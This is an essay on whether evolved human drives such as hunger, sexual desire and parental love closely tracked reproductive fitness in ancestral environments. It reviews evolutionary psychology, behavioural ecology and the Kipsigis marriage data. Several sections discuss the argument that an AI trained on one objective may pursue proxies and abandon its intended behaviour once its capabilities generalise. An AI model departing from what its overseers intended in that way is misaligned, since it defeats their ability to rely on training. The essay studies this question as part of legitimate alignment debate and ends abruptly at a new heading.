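# How well evolved drives tracked fitness in ancestral environments

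## Drives, fitness and the ancestral environment

Hunger, sexual desire, parental love and the wish for status are evolved drives. They are common today because animals that had them left more descendants than animals that lacked them or had different versions of them. According to a familiar account, these drives served reproduction well while people lived by hunting and gathering, but farming, cities, refined sugar and contraception then broke the connection. On this account, people overeat and have sex without having children because the world changed faster than the drives could.

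The account assumes that drives tracked fitness closely before the connection broke. Wanting sweet food, sex and high standing may once have led people to reproduce nearly as much as they could have in those conditions. Or these drives may only have led to more reproduction than the rival motives they displaced. This is a much weaker standard, and the only one that selection by itself ensures. Whether drives ever came close to the stronger standard is an empirical question, but assessing the evidence requires defining some terms first.

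### Drives and proxies

A drive makes an animal seek or avoid something without fixing how it does so. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) distinguishes motives from reflexes by whether the animal will perform an arbitrary action to get what it seeks. An organism that moves up a chemical gradient toward a nutrient is making a fixed response, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food, and learns to pull a chain when the lever stops working, wants the food.

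Animals rarely want reproduction as such. A squirrel hoards nuts, probably without any notion of winter and certainly without a plan for its descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warn against inferring "animals strive for fitness" from "selection favours fitness". Selection acts on populations, whereas striving happens in an individual animal's mind, and an animal need not strive for what selection favours.

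Drives respond to proxies, which are features of the world that correlate with fitness but are not fitness itself. Sweetness is a common example. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that flavour correlated with nutrition, which in turn correlated with reproductive success. Either correlation can be imperfect, since some sweet fruit is poor food and a well-fed animal may still fail to find a mate.

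The literature on why animals rely on proxies for fitness is mostly in economics and theoretical biology. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* gives three reasons. Selection acts by chance and without direction, over spans far longer than a lifetime. Animals keep meeting situations for which selection could not have specified a response in advance. Gathering and processing information also takes resources. The paper compares selection to an employer who can act only through agents and has only indirect control over them. An animal choosing between two berries, for example, cannot observe how each would affect its number of descendants, so it has to choose by something it can detect, such as taste.

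### Fitness as a comparison between designs

Biologists who study adaptation usually use "fitness" to mean the expected genetic contribution of a design to later generations, compared with rival designs, whereas in ordinary speech the fittest animal is the one that leaves the most young. A design is whatever animals of the same genotype share, such as an appetite for sugar of a certain strength. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, illustrate the difference with an old example from philosophy, in which a falling tree kills one of two identical organisms. The survivor has higher realised fitness, meaning actual reproductive output, but both have the same expected fitness because the death had nothing to do with how either was built. Selection responds to expected fitness, so a single childless person with strong parental feelings is no evidence that parental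 love is a poor design.

Kaj Sotala uses peppered moths to illustrate selection in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, an essay on the use of evolution in arguments about AI. If 1% of a light-coloured moth's offspring live to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the light form's fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, the dark form's fitness is about 4. Starting from equal numbers, the dark form makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

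That calculation compares the dark form only with other colourings that existed in the population. A colouring with a fitness of 6 may have been physically possible, but if no mutation produced it, the dark form still spreads. Tooby and Cosmides's definition of an adaptation likewise requires it to have promoted its own genetic basis "better than the alternative designs existing in the population during the period of selection".

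The definition leaves open how closely drives track fitness, so they need not be crude. Small improvements over existing alternatives can accumulate over millions of years into something as intricate as the vertebrate eye. Tooby and Cosmides require evidence of precision, economy and efficiency before they call something an adaptation.

### Counting relatives

Explaining parental love and the readiness to help a brother or sister requires a measure of fitness that includes effects on relatives' reproduction. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) called this measure inclusive fitness. It counts an individual's own reproduction in full and weights the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives by relatedness, the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene by descent. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and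 one eighth for first cousins.

The resulting condition is Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a costly act of help when

*c* < *b* × *r*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient (both in offspring) and *r* their relatedness. Suppose a woman gives away food that would have let her raise one more child, and the recipient raises three more as a result.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Weighted benefit | Cost | Net effect on inclusive fitness |
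|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Half-sister | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | 1 | −0.625 |

If helping a relative leaves the helper with one fewer child, a tendency to help would spread only if the help gave a full sibling more than two extra children, a half-sibling more than four, or a cousin more than eight. A tendency to give help that adds between two and eight children would therefore spread if directed at full sisters but not at cousins.

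If the sister later returns the favour and the woman raises two extra children with her help, those two should be credited to the sister. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, point out that crediting a helper with both the help she gives and the help she receives counts some offspring twice and makes helping look better than it is. Hamilton avoided this by first "stripping" the effects of an individual's social surroundings from its fitness.

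Biologists currently disagree about how much of the social environment's effect to strip out when measuring inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits an individual receives from its social partners, and they argue that organisms appear designed to maximise this instead. Wild and West reply that the proposal rests on a misreading of Hamilton's procedure, which they say removes only the effects peculiar to one individual's surroundings and keeps the population's average social conditions. They also argue that the folk measure alone does not predict the direction of selection. Their reply looks persuasive on the cases they work through. The dispute probably matters little for hunger, but it matters more for parental care and help among kin, where much of a drive's effect falls on others.

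Both camps are describing how organisms appear to be designed. Wild and West call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that organisms look as if built to maximise fitness, and *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* adds the condition that the effects of social acts are additive. Authors also differ in what they assign inclusive fitness to. Hamilton spoke of the inclusive fitness of an individual, though his mathematics dealt in averages over genotypes. Other authors, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes, apply the term to a trait or strategy. That usage suits drives better, since many individuals have the same drive.

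### The ancestral environment

Whether a drive promotes fitness depends on conditions, so a claim that it once did so must specify those conditions. In *Attachment and loss*, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969), who studied the tie between infants and their mothers, called them man's "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a term still in use. He adapted it from Heinz Hartmann's phrase "ordinary expectable environment". Bowlby meant the habitat that humans occupied for about two million years, before the changes of the last few thousand. He estimated that the ten thousand years since farming began make up no more than 0.5% of human existence. He drew on living hunter-gatherers, archaeology and field studies of ground-living primates to describe the older habitat. He added that the idea did not imply that the old environment was better or its inhabitants happier.

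Tooby and Cosmides redefined the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that ancestral populations met, not a particular place, habitat or period. Each condition is weighted by how often it occurred and how much it affected fitness. If a drought came one year in twenty and killed a third of the children, it could have shaped human appetite more than the nineteen ordinary years between droughts.

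Each trait also has its own composite of ancestral conditions. For the eye, these include the behaviour of light over a very long period, whereas for language they begin when the faculty first started to appear. Tooby and Cosmides still use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human case because they think its time depth suits nearly all human adaptations. They name the ability of herding peoples to digest milk after weaning as one of the few exceptions.

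Treating the ancestral environment as a composite answers the common complaint that no single ancestral way of life ever existed, because a composite can include as much variation as there was. But it also makes "fitted to the ancestral environment" a weaker claim. A drive may have been the best available on average and still have misfired in a good share of the particular years, places and families being averaged.

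The composite is harder to reconstruct than to define. Tooby and Cosmides propose inferring past conditions partly from present adaptations, so that eyes are evidence of light and male sexual jealousy is evidence of female infidelity. They concede that this sounds circular, but answer that hundreds of adaptations check one another. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn what the past contained, but it helps less in measuring how closely drives fitted it. If past conditions are inferred by assuming that a drive suited them, they cannot then be used to measure how well it did, so the measurement needs independent evidence. Bourrat and Griffiths treat the difficulty of estimating past conditions as a real limit on this kind of explanation. One of the safer cases they give is the near disappearance of gut worms from rich countries, a recent and recorded change in a condition that had been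 roughly constant through human evolution.

### Mismatch and old looseness

Mismatch occurs when a trait fails to serve fitness because conditions differ from those in which it was selected. Bourrat and Griffiths trace the idea to "adaptive lag", which the mid-twentieth-century founders of modern evolutionary theory took for granted, and find the first use of "mismatch" for it in a 1988 paper on chronic disease by Eaton, Konner and Shostak. It arises when the environment changes faster than the organism can adjust, whether by evolving, by developing differently or through day-to-day physiology.

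In an example from Tooby and Cosmides, humans seem to lose sexual interest in people they lived with closely during the first years of life. Among foragers, those people were commonly siblings, so the mechanism lowered the risk of inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, adults raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. The children grew up to avoid one another as partners because the mechanism still responded to early closeness, even though that closeness no longer indicated kinship.

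The same mechanism can fail without any change of conditions. It would presumably have responded to an orphan from another family raised in a forager camp, but not to a half-brother raised two valleys away. Any imperfect cue produces such errors. Bourrat and Griffiths describe a water flea that grows defensive armour when it detects the chemical traces of predators. If those traces accompany real predators in eight pools out of ten, the armour is wasted in the other two, as it was for the flea's ancestors. They class such errors as a form of mismatch, "simple developmental mismatch". It is clearer to reserve *mismatch* for failures caused by changed conditions, and to use *old looseness* for inaccuracy that was present under the conditions that selected the drive.

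Imperfect cues are only one reason drives tracked fitness loosely even in ancestral environments. Bourrat and Griffiths note that textbooks of evolutionary medicine list mismatch alongside other explanations of poor adaptation, including constraints on what evolution can produce and accidents of a population's history. A better design may never have arisen, or may have arisen and disappeared by chance.

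A drive that seems to track fitness loosely may still be hard to improve on. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* reports that a handful of studies found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. This seems poor for a drive in something close to its usual setting, but a better memory might have drawbacks, and the figure alone does not show how many more young a squirrel with one would leave. Similarly, the water flea's rule wastes armour in two pools out of ten, but it may still be the best that any animal with its senses could follow.

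Present-day behaviour seldom shows whether a drive fails because the environment has changed (mismatch) or because the drive never tracked fitness closely. A taste for sugar that harms people in a city full of cheap sweets might have guided foragers almost perfectly, or it might have been a rough guide that did less damage when sugar was scarce. Either history could produce the same behaviour today. For earlier populations, however, mismatch alone predicts a small loss of fitness, whereas loose tracking predicts a substantial one.

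How closely evolved drives tracked fitness matters to an argument about AI that treats natural selection as a training process. According to this argument, selection "trained" humans on reproductive success, and their drives met that criterion until technology changed their circumstances, so an AI trained to behave well might likewise depart from its criterion after training ends. In a passage from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky places the human departure in a late, fast burst of technology that included contraception, rather than at the start of farming. In the comments on Sotala's essay, which is also titled *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a defender of the analogy says that the drives "reliably caused" what the ancestral environment selected for, and that their consequences changed later. If that is right, humans did well in training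 and nothing in those results indicated the later departure. If the drives tracked fitness only loosely all along, part of the failure was already present during training, and the modern departure is a smaller change. Sotala doubts the premise as it applies to sex, because desire alone was never enough to produce children who survived, and people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before they had contraceptives.

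## The view that drives fitted until conditions changed

In a passage from *The Moral Animal* quoted by Econlib (2010), Robert Wright argues that selection gave people a love of sex and then a love of the babies that arrived nine months later, rather than an overwhelming wish for children, and that this worked until contraceptive technology appeared. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, set out the reasoning behind this account at length, and the anthropologist Donald Symons defended it in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. They were arguing against researchers who explained people's behavior by showing that it increases their reproduction today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later brought the account into the debate about AI.

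### From past conditions to present behaviour

An animal receives its genes at conception, so its design can reflect only what happened to its ancestors. Selection happening now can change only later generations. Tooby and Cosmides add that recent history has little effect on complex adaptations, because each one requires many genes to spread through the population. They compare the last 500 human generations, roughly the period since farming began, with the last 50,000, and judge the longer period a hundred times more important.

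Selection can also respond only to conditions that recur. Symons illustrates this with male sexual desire. Suppose that men who preferred women at the start of their fertile years left more descendants than other men. Selection could then have produced only a mechanism that responds to visible features that went with age for many generations, perhaps skin texture or facial proportions, rather than to age itself. Women in societies with contraception look youthful for longer than ancestral women did, so those features are now a less exact guide to age.

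An animal runs the mechanisms it has inherited. It does not work out which action would yield the most fitness, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that it could not. They imagine a six-month-old infant whose body devotes 12% of its metabolic activity to the immune system when it might have devoted 14%. The difference may affect everything the child later does, including its reproduction at age 42, but nothing the infant can detect shows which figure is better. Adults can plan, but they plan for nearer goals than fitness, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. Tooby and Cosmides therefore call humans "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". Symons compares a general rule to maximise offspring to a chess program that consists only of the instruction "win".

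If this is right, behaviour serves fitness only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. In an ordinary stream, sound is presumably a good guide to leaks. Similarly, saccharin gives humans the sweet taste that once indicated nutritious food, but provides no nutrition.

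Symons calls an environment novel when at least one feature to which a species is adapted lies outside its historical range. He thinks that most features that matter to human development, such as gravity, temperature and conditions in the womb, are still within their historical ranges, so the argument does not predict that modern behaviour will fail in general. But a single new item can do a lot of damage. He cites fieldwork by Bailey among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for a supply that lasted twelve hours, and walk back the same day. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men tended to be less successful in obtaining wives.

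### Evidence from design

The evidence for this view comes mostly from how well a mechanism suits a particular job. Tooby and Cosmides take their standards of precision, economy and reliability from the biologist George Williams. They use these standards to argue that the more closely a mechanism matches a problem that ancestors met repeatedly, the less likely the match is to have arisen by chance. The lens of the eye, which focuses light on the retina, is an easy case. Symons remarks that comparing the fertility of people whose lenses focus well and badly would be pointless, since no result could undermine the evidence of the lens itself.

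Motives are harder to assess than lenses, but Symons offers pregnancy sickness as a possible example. Margie Profet had proposed that the nausea and food aversions of early pregnancy protect the embryo from toxins in plants and bacteria. The timing fits this proposal, since the sickness comes in the first three months, when the embryo's organs are forming. So do the aversions, which are to bitter and pungent tastes and smells that often indicate toxins. A few ethnographic reports describe cultures without pregnancy sickness, nearly all of which live on maize. That diet is new in evolutionary terms, and its shortage of niacin may prevent the mechanism from developing. Symons leaves open whether the sickness is otherwise universal.

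Evidence of this kind can show what a motive is for, but it reveals much less about how closely the motive tracked fitness. Suppose the food aversions of pregnancy sickness also made ancestral women refuse much safe and nourishing food. The timing and the target would be the same, and the sickness would still look designed to protect the embryo. To tell how good the mechanism was, we would need to estimate what women lost by refusing that food and compare it with what they gained by avoiding toxins.

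### Why this view sets offspring counts aside

Symons distinguishes adaptation, which concerns how selection shaped a design in the past, from adaptiveness, which concerns whether behaviour promotes reproduction now. Counting people's children is evidence about adaptiveness but a poor test of adaptation, even for a mechanism that works. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest young, because they were the sickest to begin with. A trait may also go with having many children only because a third factor, such as wealth, causes both. A survey of living people also leaves out everyone who has died.

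Tooby and Cosmides also object that lifetime reproduction combines the effects of every mechanism a person has. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people since the start of farming have reproduced very successfully on average. But better food production and public health may account for all of that growth. Most other mechanisms could have stopped working properly in the same period, and no one could tell from the total number of offspring.

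Tooby and Cosmides find more to learn from what people ignore. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, but their neighbours showed little interest in copying them. If people had a drive to have as many descendants as possible, the neighbours should have been intensely curious about the Hutterites' methods. Tooby and Cosmides consider a hypothesis from Turke and Draper a promising explanation of small modern families. Under this hypothesis, prosperous women in industrial societies may feel poor because they judge their resources by the number of relatives living nearby, as a forager sensibly would, and so have fewer children than they could support.

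This criticism succeeds against explaining a drive by its present effects. It is weaker against using offspring counts to measure how closely drives tracked fitness, because evidence of design does not show how close the match was. Tooby and Cosmides themselves point out that calling behaviour "adaptive" means little until someone specifies the alternatives it is being compared with. Once those are specified, counts from people living in roughly ancestral conditions would be relevant, although the problems of third factors and the missing dead would remain.

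### Sugar, ice cream and contraception

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies the account to how AI systems acquire goals. He compares inclusive fitness to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. He argues that training an AI on such a measure need not make the AI pursue it, just as selection did not make people pursue fitness.

Taste is the usual example. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection could connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system far more easily than build in a concept of nutrition. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand metabolism. But the tastiest foods are now unhealthy, and a person who ate nothing else would find it harder to attract a mate and have children. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* contrasts humans with an organism born with a concept of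 fitness and the belief that fatty food promotes it. That organism would never have invented "condoms or cookies", and it would stop eating fatty food once it learned that the belief was no longer true.

Yudkowsky's ice cream example makes a separate point about prediction. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, an essay about the example, he imagines aliens who have studied human evolution closely. They could work out that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty, and might guess bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, but they would not guess ice cream. Knowing what selection favoured is therefore not enough to predict what people will want once they have many more options. This argument would hold even if taste had been only a rough guide to nutrition in the past.

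Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), focuses on what happened when human intelligence grew. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they cannot reason about fitness. Humans became able to reason about it, but they still ate and had sex for the old reasons, and they invented condoms. Soares predicts that, similarly, an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations but the good behaviour it showed in training will not.

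Yudkowsky also differs from Symons in claiming that the break came late and fast. In *AGI Ruin*, he places the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and he attributes the later break to more self-reflection and faster cultural change as well as to technology. Symons traces the trouble to the domestication of plants and animals, which he says began accelerating change without precedent in human history. By Tooby and Cosmides's argument, total numbers can rise while particular drives fail, so the growth of farming populations does not establish the later date for when hunger or the wish for status began to fail.

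### How close a fit each author claims

Wright makes the boldest claim, at least for sex and parental love, because he holds that the design faltered only with contraception. Yudkowsky comes close to this claim in *AGI Ruin* when he writes of an ancestral "alignment" that later broke. When he calls the loss function "exact", he is describing the criterion, and when he writes that ancestral humans were "optimized very strictly around this one thing", he is describing the process of selection. Both phrases are easy to misread as claims about how closely the resulting drives tracked fitness.

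Elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares sound more modest. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe human desires as "only weakly and indirectly connected" to what selection built people to do, and Soares calls such motives "mere-shallow-correlates" of inclusive fitness. Those remarks mainly concern what people want, not how many descendants those desires produced. Without contraception, a man who wanted only sex and the company of his children might have left nearly as many descendants as a man who wanted descendants. Motives that have little to do with fitness can therefore still produce results that closely fit it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate how close the results were, which is what Sotala questions in the objection about sex.

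Tooby and Cosmides make a weaker claim than "exact in the ancestral environment". By their definition, an adaptation need only have beaten its rivals in the population. They look for an "improbably close coordination" between a mechanism and past conditions, but this means closer than chance would produce, which may be well short of the best possible. They describe an evolved response as a "best bet" based on long-run averages. In their hypothetical example, men responded with potentially lethal violence on 24% of the occasions when they discovered that their mates had been unfaithful, and selection set women's responses by that average. Such a response would still have been wrong for many of the women who had it.

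Symons is even further from claiming an exact fit. He thinks that before farming, some important condition must have moved outside its historical range many times for one group or another, which would have put those groups in novel environments too. He also objects to describing modern behaviour as "off track", because he thinks no part of a human being has ever contained a general aim of maximising fitness from which behaviour could depart.

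The long duration of human evolution offers some support for a closer fit between drives and fitness. Symons notes that correlations too small to detect can matter greatly over evolutionary time. In the simplest model of selection, a design with a 1% advantage spreads from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in about 1,400 generations. A study of a few hundred families could not reliably detect an advantage that small. Over 50,000 generations, selection should have removed even small inefficiencies in hunger or parental love, provided better variants arose and conditions stayed stable long enough for them to spread.

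## The view that behaviour adjusts and still serves fitness

People lived on savannas, in forests and on cold coasts long before anyone farmed. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour varies with their surroundings, think selection should have favoured people who could respond to local advantages and disadvantages, because a fixed habit that served one group well might not have suited its neighbours. That flexibility should work across many environments, including some that our ancestors never encountered. If so, drives may have continued to promote fitness after people began farming and living in towns.

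In *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, Irons and Cronk trace the school to a 1979 volume of studies that Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons edited. Its other members include Eric Alden Smith, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Paul Turke. Turke also proposed that prosperous women feel poor when few relatives live nearby, so members of the school do not deny every mismatch.

### Rules that depend on conditions

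In *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior*, Smith (2000) explains that behavioural ecologists describe behaviour by conditional rules of the form "do one thing in this context and another in that one". Under a single rule, for example, a forager might share meat widely when hunting is unreliable and keep more of it when every hunter comes home with something.

The researchers usually do not know what mental mechanisms carry out such a rule. They assume that genes, evolutionary history and the workings of the mind limit behaviour so little that a first model can ignore them, an assumption the biologist Alan Grafen called the "phenotypic gambit". Smith concludes that people should be well adapted to most features of their present environment, with little adaptive lag. But the gambit is a working assumption, and it partly presupposes a close fit between drives and fitness.

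The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, an early critic, objected that many peoples have no words for fractions and so could not work out how closely they are related to anyone. Irons and Cronk answer with Richard Dawkins's remark that a snail grows a logarithmic spiral without a table of logarithms. Behavioural ecologists therefore agree with Tooby and Cosmides that nobody needs to calculate fitness, but the two sides disagree about how far conditions can depart from ancestral ones while inherited mechanisms still produce good results. Brown and Richerson (2014) report that many scholars no longer regard the rival evolutionary approaches as distinct, but the two sides' expectations on this point still differ widely.

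### Testing the claim

A behavioural ecologist models what would serve fitness in a given situation, derives a prediction and compares it with what people do. Chagnon and Bugos, for instance, studied a filmed axe fight in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon, where almost everyone was related to everyone else. People who fought on the same side were more closely related to one another than the village average, and less closely related to their opponents.

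Irons and Cronk stress that such predictions are statistical, so only a large number of cases can test them. Essock-Vitale and McGuire used fifteen studies of various societies to carry out thirty tests of whether kinship and reciprocity make people more likely to help. Twenty-seven tests supported the predictions, one went against them and two were unclear. If kinship and reciprocity made no difference, about half the tests should have supported the predictions. The result is good evidence that people favour kin and those who repay them, but it does not show how close their help came to the amount that would have maximised fitness.

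### Land and marriage among the Kipsigis

The polygyny threshold model, which comes from research on birds, describes when a female would do better to join a male who already has a mate than to choose a bachelor. Suppose a bachelor has 20 acres, while a married man has 60 and would divide them equally between two wives, giving each 30. A woman gains by becoming his second wife if the extra ten acres are worth more to her than what she loses by sharing a husband. The polygyny threshold is the difference in resources at which the two choices are equally good.

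In *Kipsigis women's preferences for wealthy men*, Borgerhoff Mulder (1990) applied the model to a people of south-western Kenya who grow maize and herd livestock. Kipsigis men own the land and cattle, may marry as many as twelve women, and divide their land equally among their wives. A bride's parents choose among her suitors, but they rarely force a match, because an unhappy wife may come home and have children whom her parents must feed.

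The model's classic prediction is that women with and without co-wives should have equal fitness, since women would keep joining richer men until the advantage disappeared. Borgerhoff Mulder considers this a weak test because it depends on many doubtful assumptions, such as that women have reliable information and all face the same options. A better test is to see whom women chose from the men available at the time. She did this for 25 men who settled at Abosi, in neighbouring Maasai territory, between 1930 and 1949. Their plots ranged from 8 to 300 acres. For each year, she divided each man's acreage by the number of his wives plus one to get the share a new wife could expect.

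The men who ranked first or second by this measure received 43% of the 29 marriages in the period. About thirteen men were available in an average year, so the top two would have received a much smaller share if the choice had been random. In a statistical model that accounted for who was available each year, a larger share of land and fewer existing wives each made a man more likely to be chosen, but his total acreage had no significant effect. This suggests that families considered what their daughter would receive, not simply how rich the man was.

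The choices did not always favour the suitor who could offer the most land. The only bride of 1934 married a bachelor with 100 acres, although a man with 300 acres and one wife could have offered her 150. He married his second wife the next year. Borgerhoff Mulder lists other things that mattered to parents, including a suitor's reputation, ties between families and, in a few cases, a large bridewealth payment that may have benefited the parents while leaving their daughter worse off.

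These findings count against the view that people can respond well only to ancestral conditions. The Kipsigis had been semi-nomadic herders, and individual rights over land developed only after colonial markets encouraged them to grow maize. Selection therefore cannot have given Kipsigis parents a specific preference for acres per wife. They must have applied a more general concern, perhaps for their daughters' food and security, to a new kind of wealth.

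The study gives less support to the idea that their choices were close to the best possible. Borgerhoff Mulder also counted the surviving children of women who had finished childbearing, in a larger sample than the Abosi marriages. The averages were as follows:

| Number of co-wives | Husband has 0–14 acres | 15–29 acres | 30–58 acres | 59–300 acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.27 | 6.75 | 7.86 | 7.33 |
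| One | 5.96 | 6.54 | 8.00 | 8.80 |
| Two | 3.00 | 5.18 | 5.24 | 6.46 |
| Three or more | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.32 |

Some of these averages are based on very few women, and the one for sole wives on the largest plots is based on only three. But the 31 women who shared a husband and 30 to 58 acres with one co-wife had more surviving children than the 33 sole wives on the smallest plots, as the model predicts. The 37 women with three or more co-wives on the largest plots had about one fewer surviving child than those 33 sole wives. Women with many co-wives still had fewer surviving children after Borgerhoff Mulder allowed for the husband's land, and she concludes that careful marriage choices did not fully make up for this disadvantage.

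A shortfall of one child in seven would be substantial, but the table cannot establish it. A woman could not know how many wives her husband would marry after her, and the women in different cells of the table may have differed in ways that affected their fertility. Some may also have had no better offer, since many landless men left to work on tea plantations. A woman's place in the order of her husband's marriages had no significant overall effect on how many children she had.

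Borgerhoff Mulder thinks it unlikely that the women were simply behaving maladaptively, because they seemed to choose sensibly at Abosi. She suggests that only some women compensated for the disadvantage, or that full compensation was rarely possible. She also suggests that cooperation between co-wives, or marriage to a high-status man, had benefited women when the Kipsigis lived as herders but no longer did, which would be a recent mismatch.

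A successful prediction of this kind shows that behaviour shifts in the direction that would raise fitness when conditions vary, but it does not show how far behaviour remains from what would maximise fitness. The fit could also be loose in the bird studies that Borgerhoff Mulder uses for comparison. Among red-winged blackbirds, the order in which females chose territories correlated only weakly (0.15) with the breeding success expected there. A successful prediction also does not identify the drive behind the behaviour, which is Symons's main complaint about studies of adaptiveness. Kipsigis parents could have made similar choices because they wanted security, liked prosperous sons-in-law or cared directly about grandchildren.

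The model has also fitted poorly outside the Kipsigis. It seems to imply that more men should have several wives where wealth is more unequal, but the pattern across societies ran the other way. Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2018) therefore reconsidered the model in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*. Behavioural ecologists can add conditions to a model that fails. This is ordinary scientific practice, but it makes any single success weaker evidence that people are near an optimum.

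### Changing the environment instead

Flexible behaviour must have limits, and modern cities might exceed them. Laland and Brown argued in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006) that people mostly avoid this problem because they make their own surroundings. Biologists call it "niche construction" when organisms change their environments, as beavers do when they build dams.

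Their first reason for expecting little lag is that people build things to suit themselves. A population that moves between heat and cold would face strong selection on its physiology if it did nothing, but clothes, fires and shelters keep the temperature at the skin within a narrow range. The body inside a house may be under much the same conditions as it would be on a savanna, even though the two places look nothing alike. Earthworms, whose ancestors lived in water, similarly change the soil by burrowing, which lets them draw in enough water to live on land with bodies still suited to aquatic life.

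People can also use culture to repair the damage that their own changes cause. Early towns exposed their inhabitants to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and Laland and Brown accept that this was a real adaptive lag. Many populations later reduced it with drains, clean water and vaccines. Where no such remedy appears, Laland and Brown expect selection on genes to remove the lag. Yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred, and the resulting malaria favoured a gene variant that protects against the disease. They also cite the ability of dairying peoples to digest milk as adults.

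Laland and Brown conclude that maladaptive behaviour should be the exception even in industrial cities, and they see no reason to expect behaviour to be more adaptive among hunter-gatherers. The exceptions they allow include destructive drug abuse and the taste for salt, fat and sugar. If they are right about the general pattern, how often drives fail today is a fair guide to how often they failed in the past.

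Most of their examples concern bodies, however, and satisfying a drive may not serve fitness in the way that protecting the body does. A coat that suits a cold person also keeps that person alive. A sweet shop suits human appetites at least as well, but supplies little nutrition. When people build a world to satisfy their drives, the result serves fitness only as far as the drives already tracked it. Technology may then widen any existing gap between drives and fitness.

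*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) records a debate between Laland and four sceptics, who raise a more general objection. They argue that natural selection systematically keeps traits that raise fitness, whereas niche construction includes every effect that organisms have on their surroundings and can lower fitness as easily as raise it. Parasites that compete within a host, for example, may use it up and kill it sooner. Laland replies that organisms could not stay alive if they altered their surroundings at random, and that selection or learning would remove habits that were harmful on average. He claims only that niche construction helps the organism on average and in the short term, and he accepts that its effects can build up and do harm over generations.

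Laland's limited claim seems reasonable for nests and burrows, which selection has refined for a very long time. It is less reassuring for recent human inventions, because selection has had little time to remove the bad ones and people learn to give up only those whose harm they notice and care about. Someone who has fewer descendants because of a pleasant invention may never have a reason to give it up.

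### Population growth as a measure of success

Laland and Brown's main evidence is human population growth. They argue that if most modern behaviour were maladaptive, the population should be falling, yet it grew fastest after people left their ancestral conditions. They concede that most evolutionary biologists compare the relative fitness of genotypes or traits rather than total population growth. Tooby and Cosmides's point about food production and public health also applies here.

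Jacob Cannell bases his argument on population size in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to Soares's use of human evolution as a warning about AI. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure humans have done more than ten thousand times better than a typical great ape species, so he considers human intelligence an example of successful alignment. He would count it as a failure if a species' intelligence had led it to stop reproducing and die out, and he points out that no one has found the ruins of such a species. This is weak evidence because, as one commenter noted, human-like intelligence may simply be rare.

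The main objection, from a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. Non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring and carriers 1.3 when the gene is rare, but these numbers fall to 0.8 and 0.9 when nearly everyone has it. The gene takes over, and the population goes from growing by a fifth each generation to shrinking by a tenth. Cannell replies that selection among larger groups works against such genes, and that humans would count as a success on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre answers that selection among groups is much weaker than selection within them.

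The objection is right about what selection compares. Cannell's measure is also weak evidence about ancestral drives, because most of the growth has come since farming began, and the drives have presumably changed little since then.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue that followed the essay, TekhneMakre proposes comparing what people do with what they could have done. Few men are eager to donate sperm, for instance, although it would be an easy way to have many more children. Cannell responds that some men have gone to great lengths to do that, even committing crimes, and that in many species most individuals never reproduce at all. TekhneMakre's comparison comes closer to measuring a shortfall than a count of the world's population does, but sperm banks are new. To learn how well drives worked before sperm banks existed, we would have to compare what people did with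 the alternatives they had at the time.

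## The view that drives were always loose proxies

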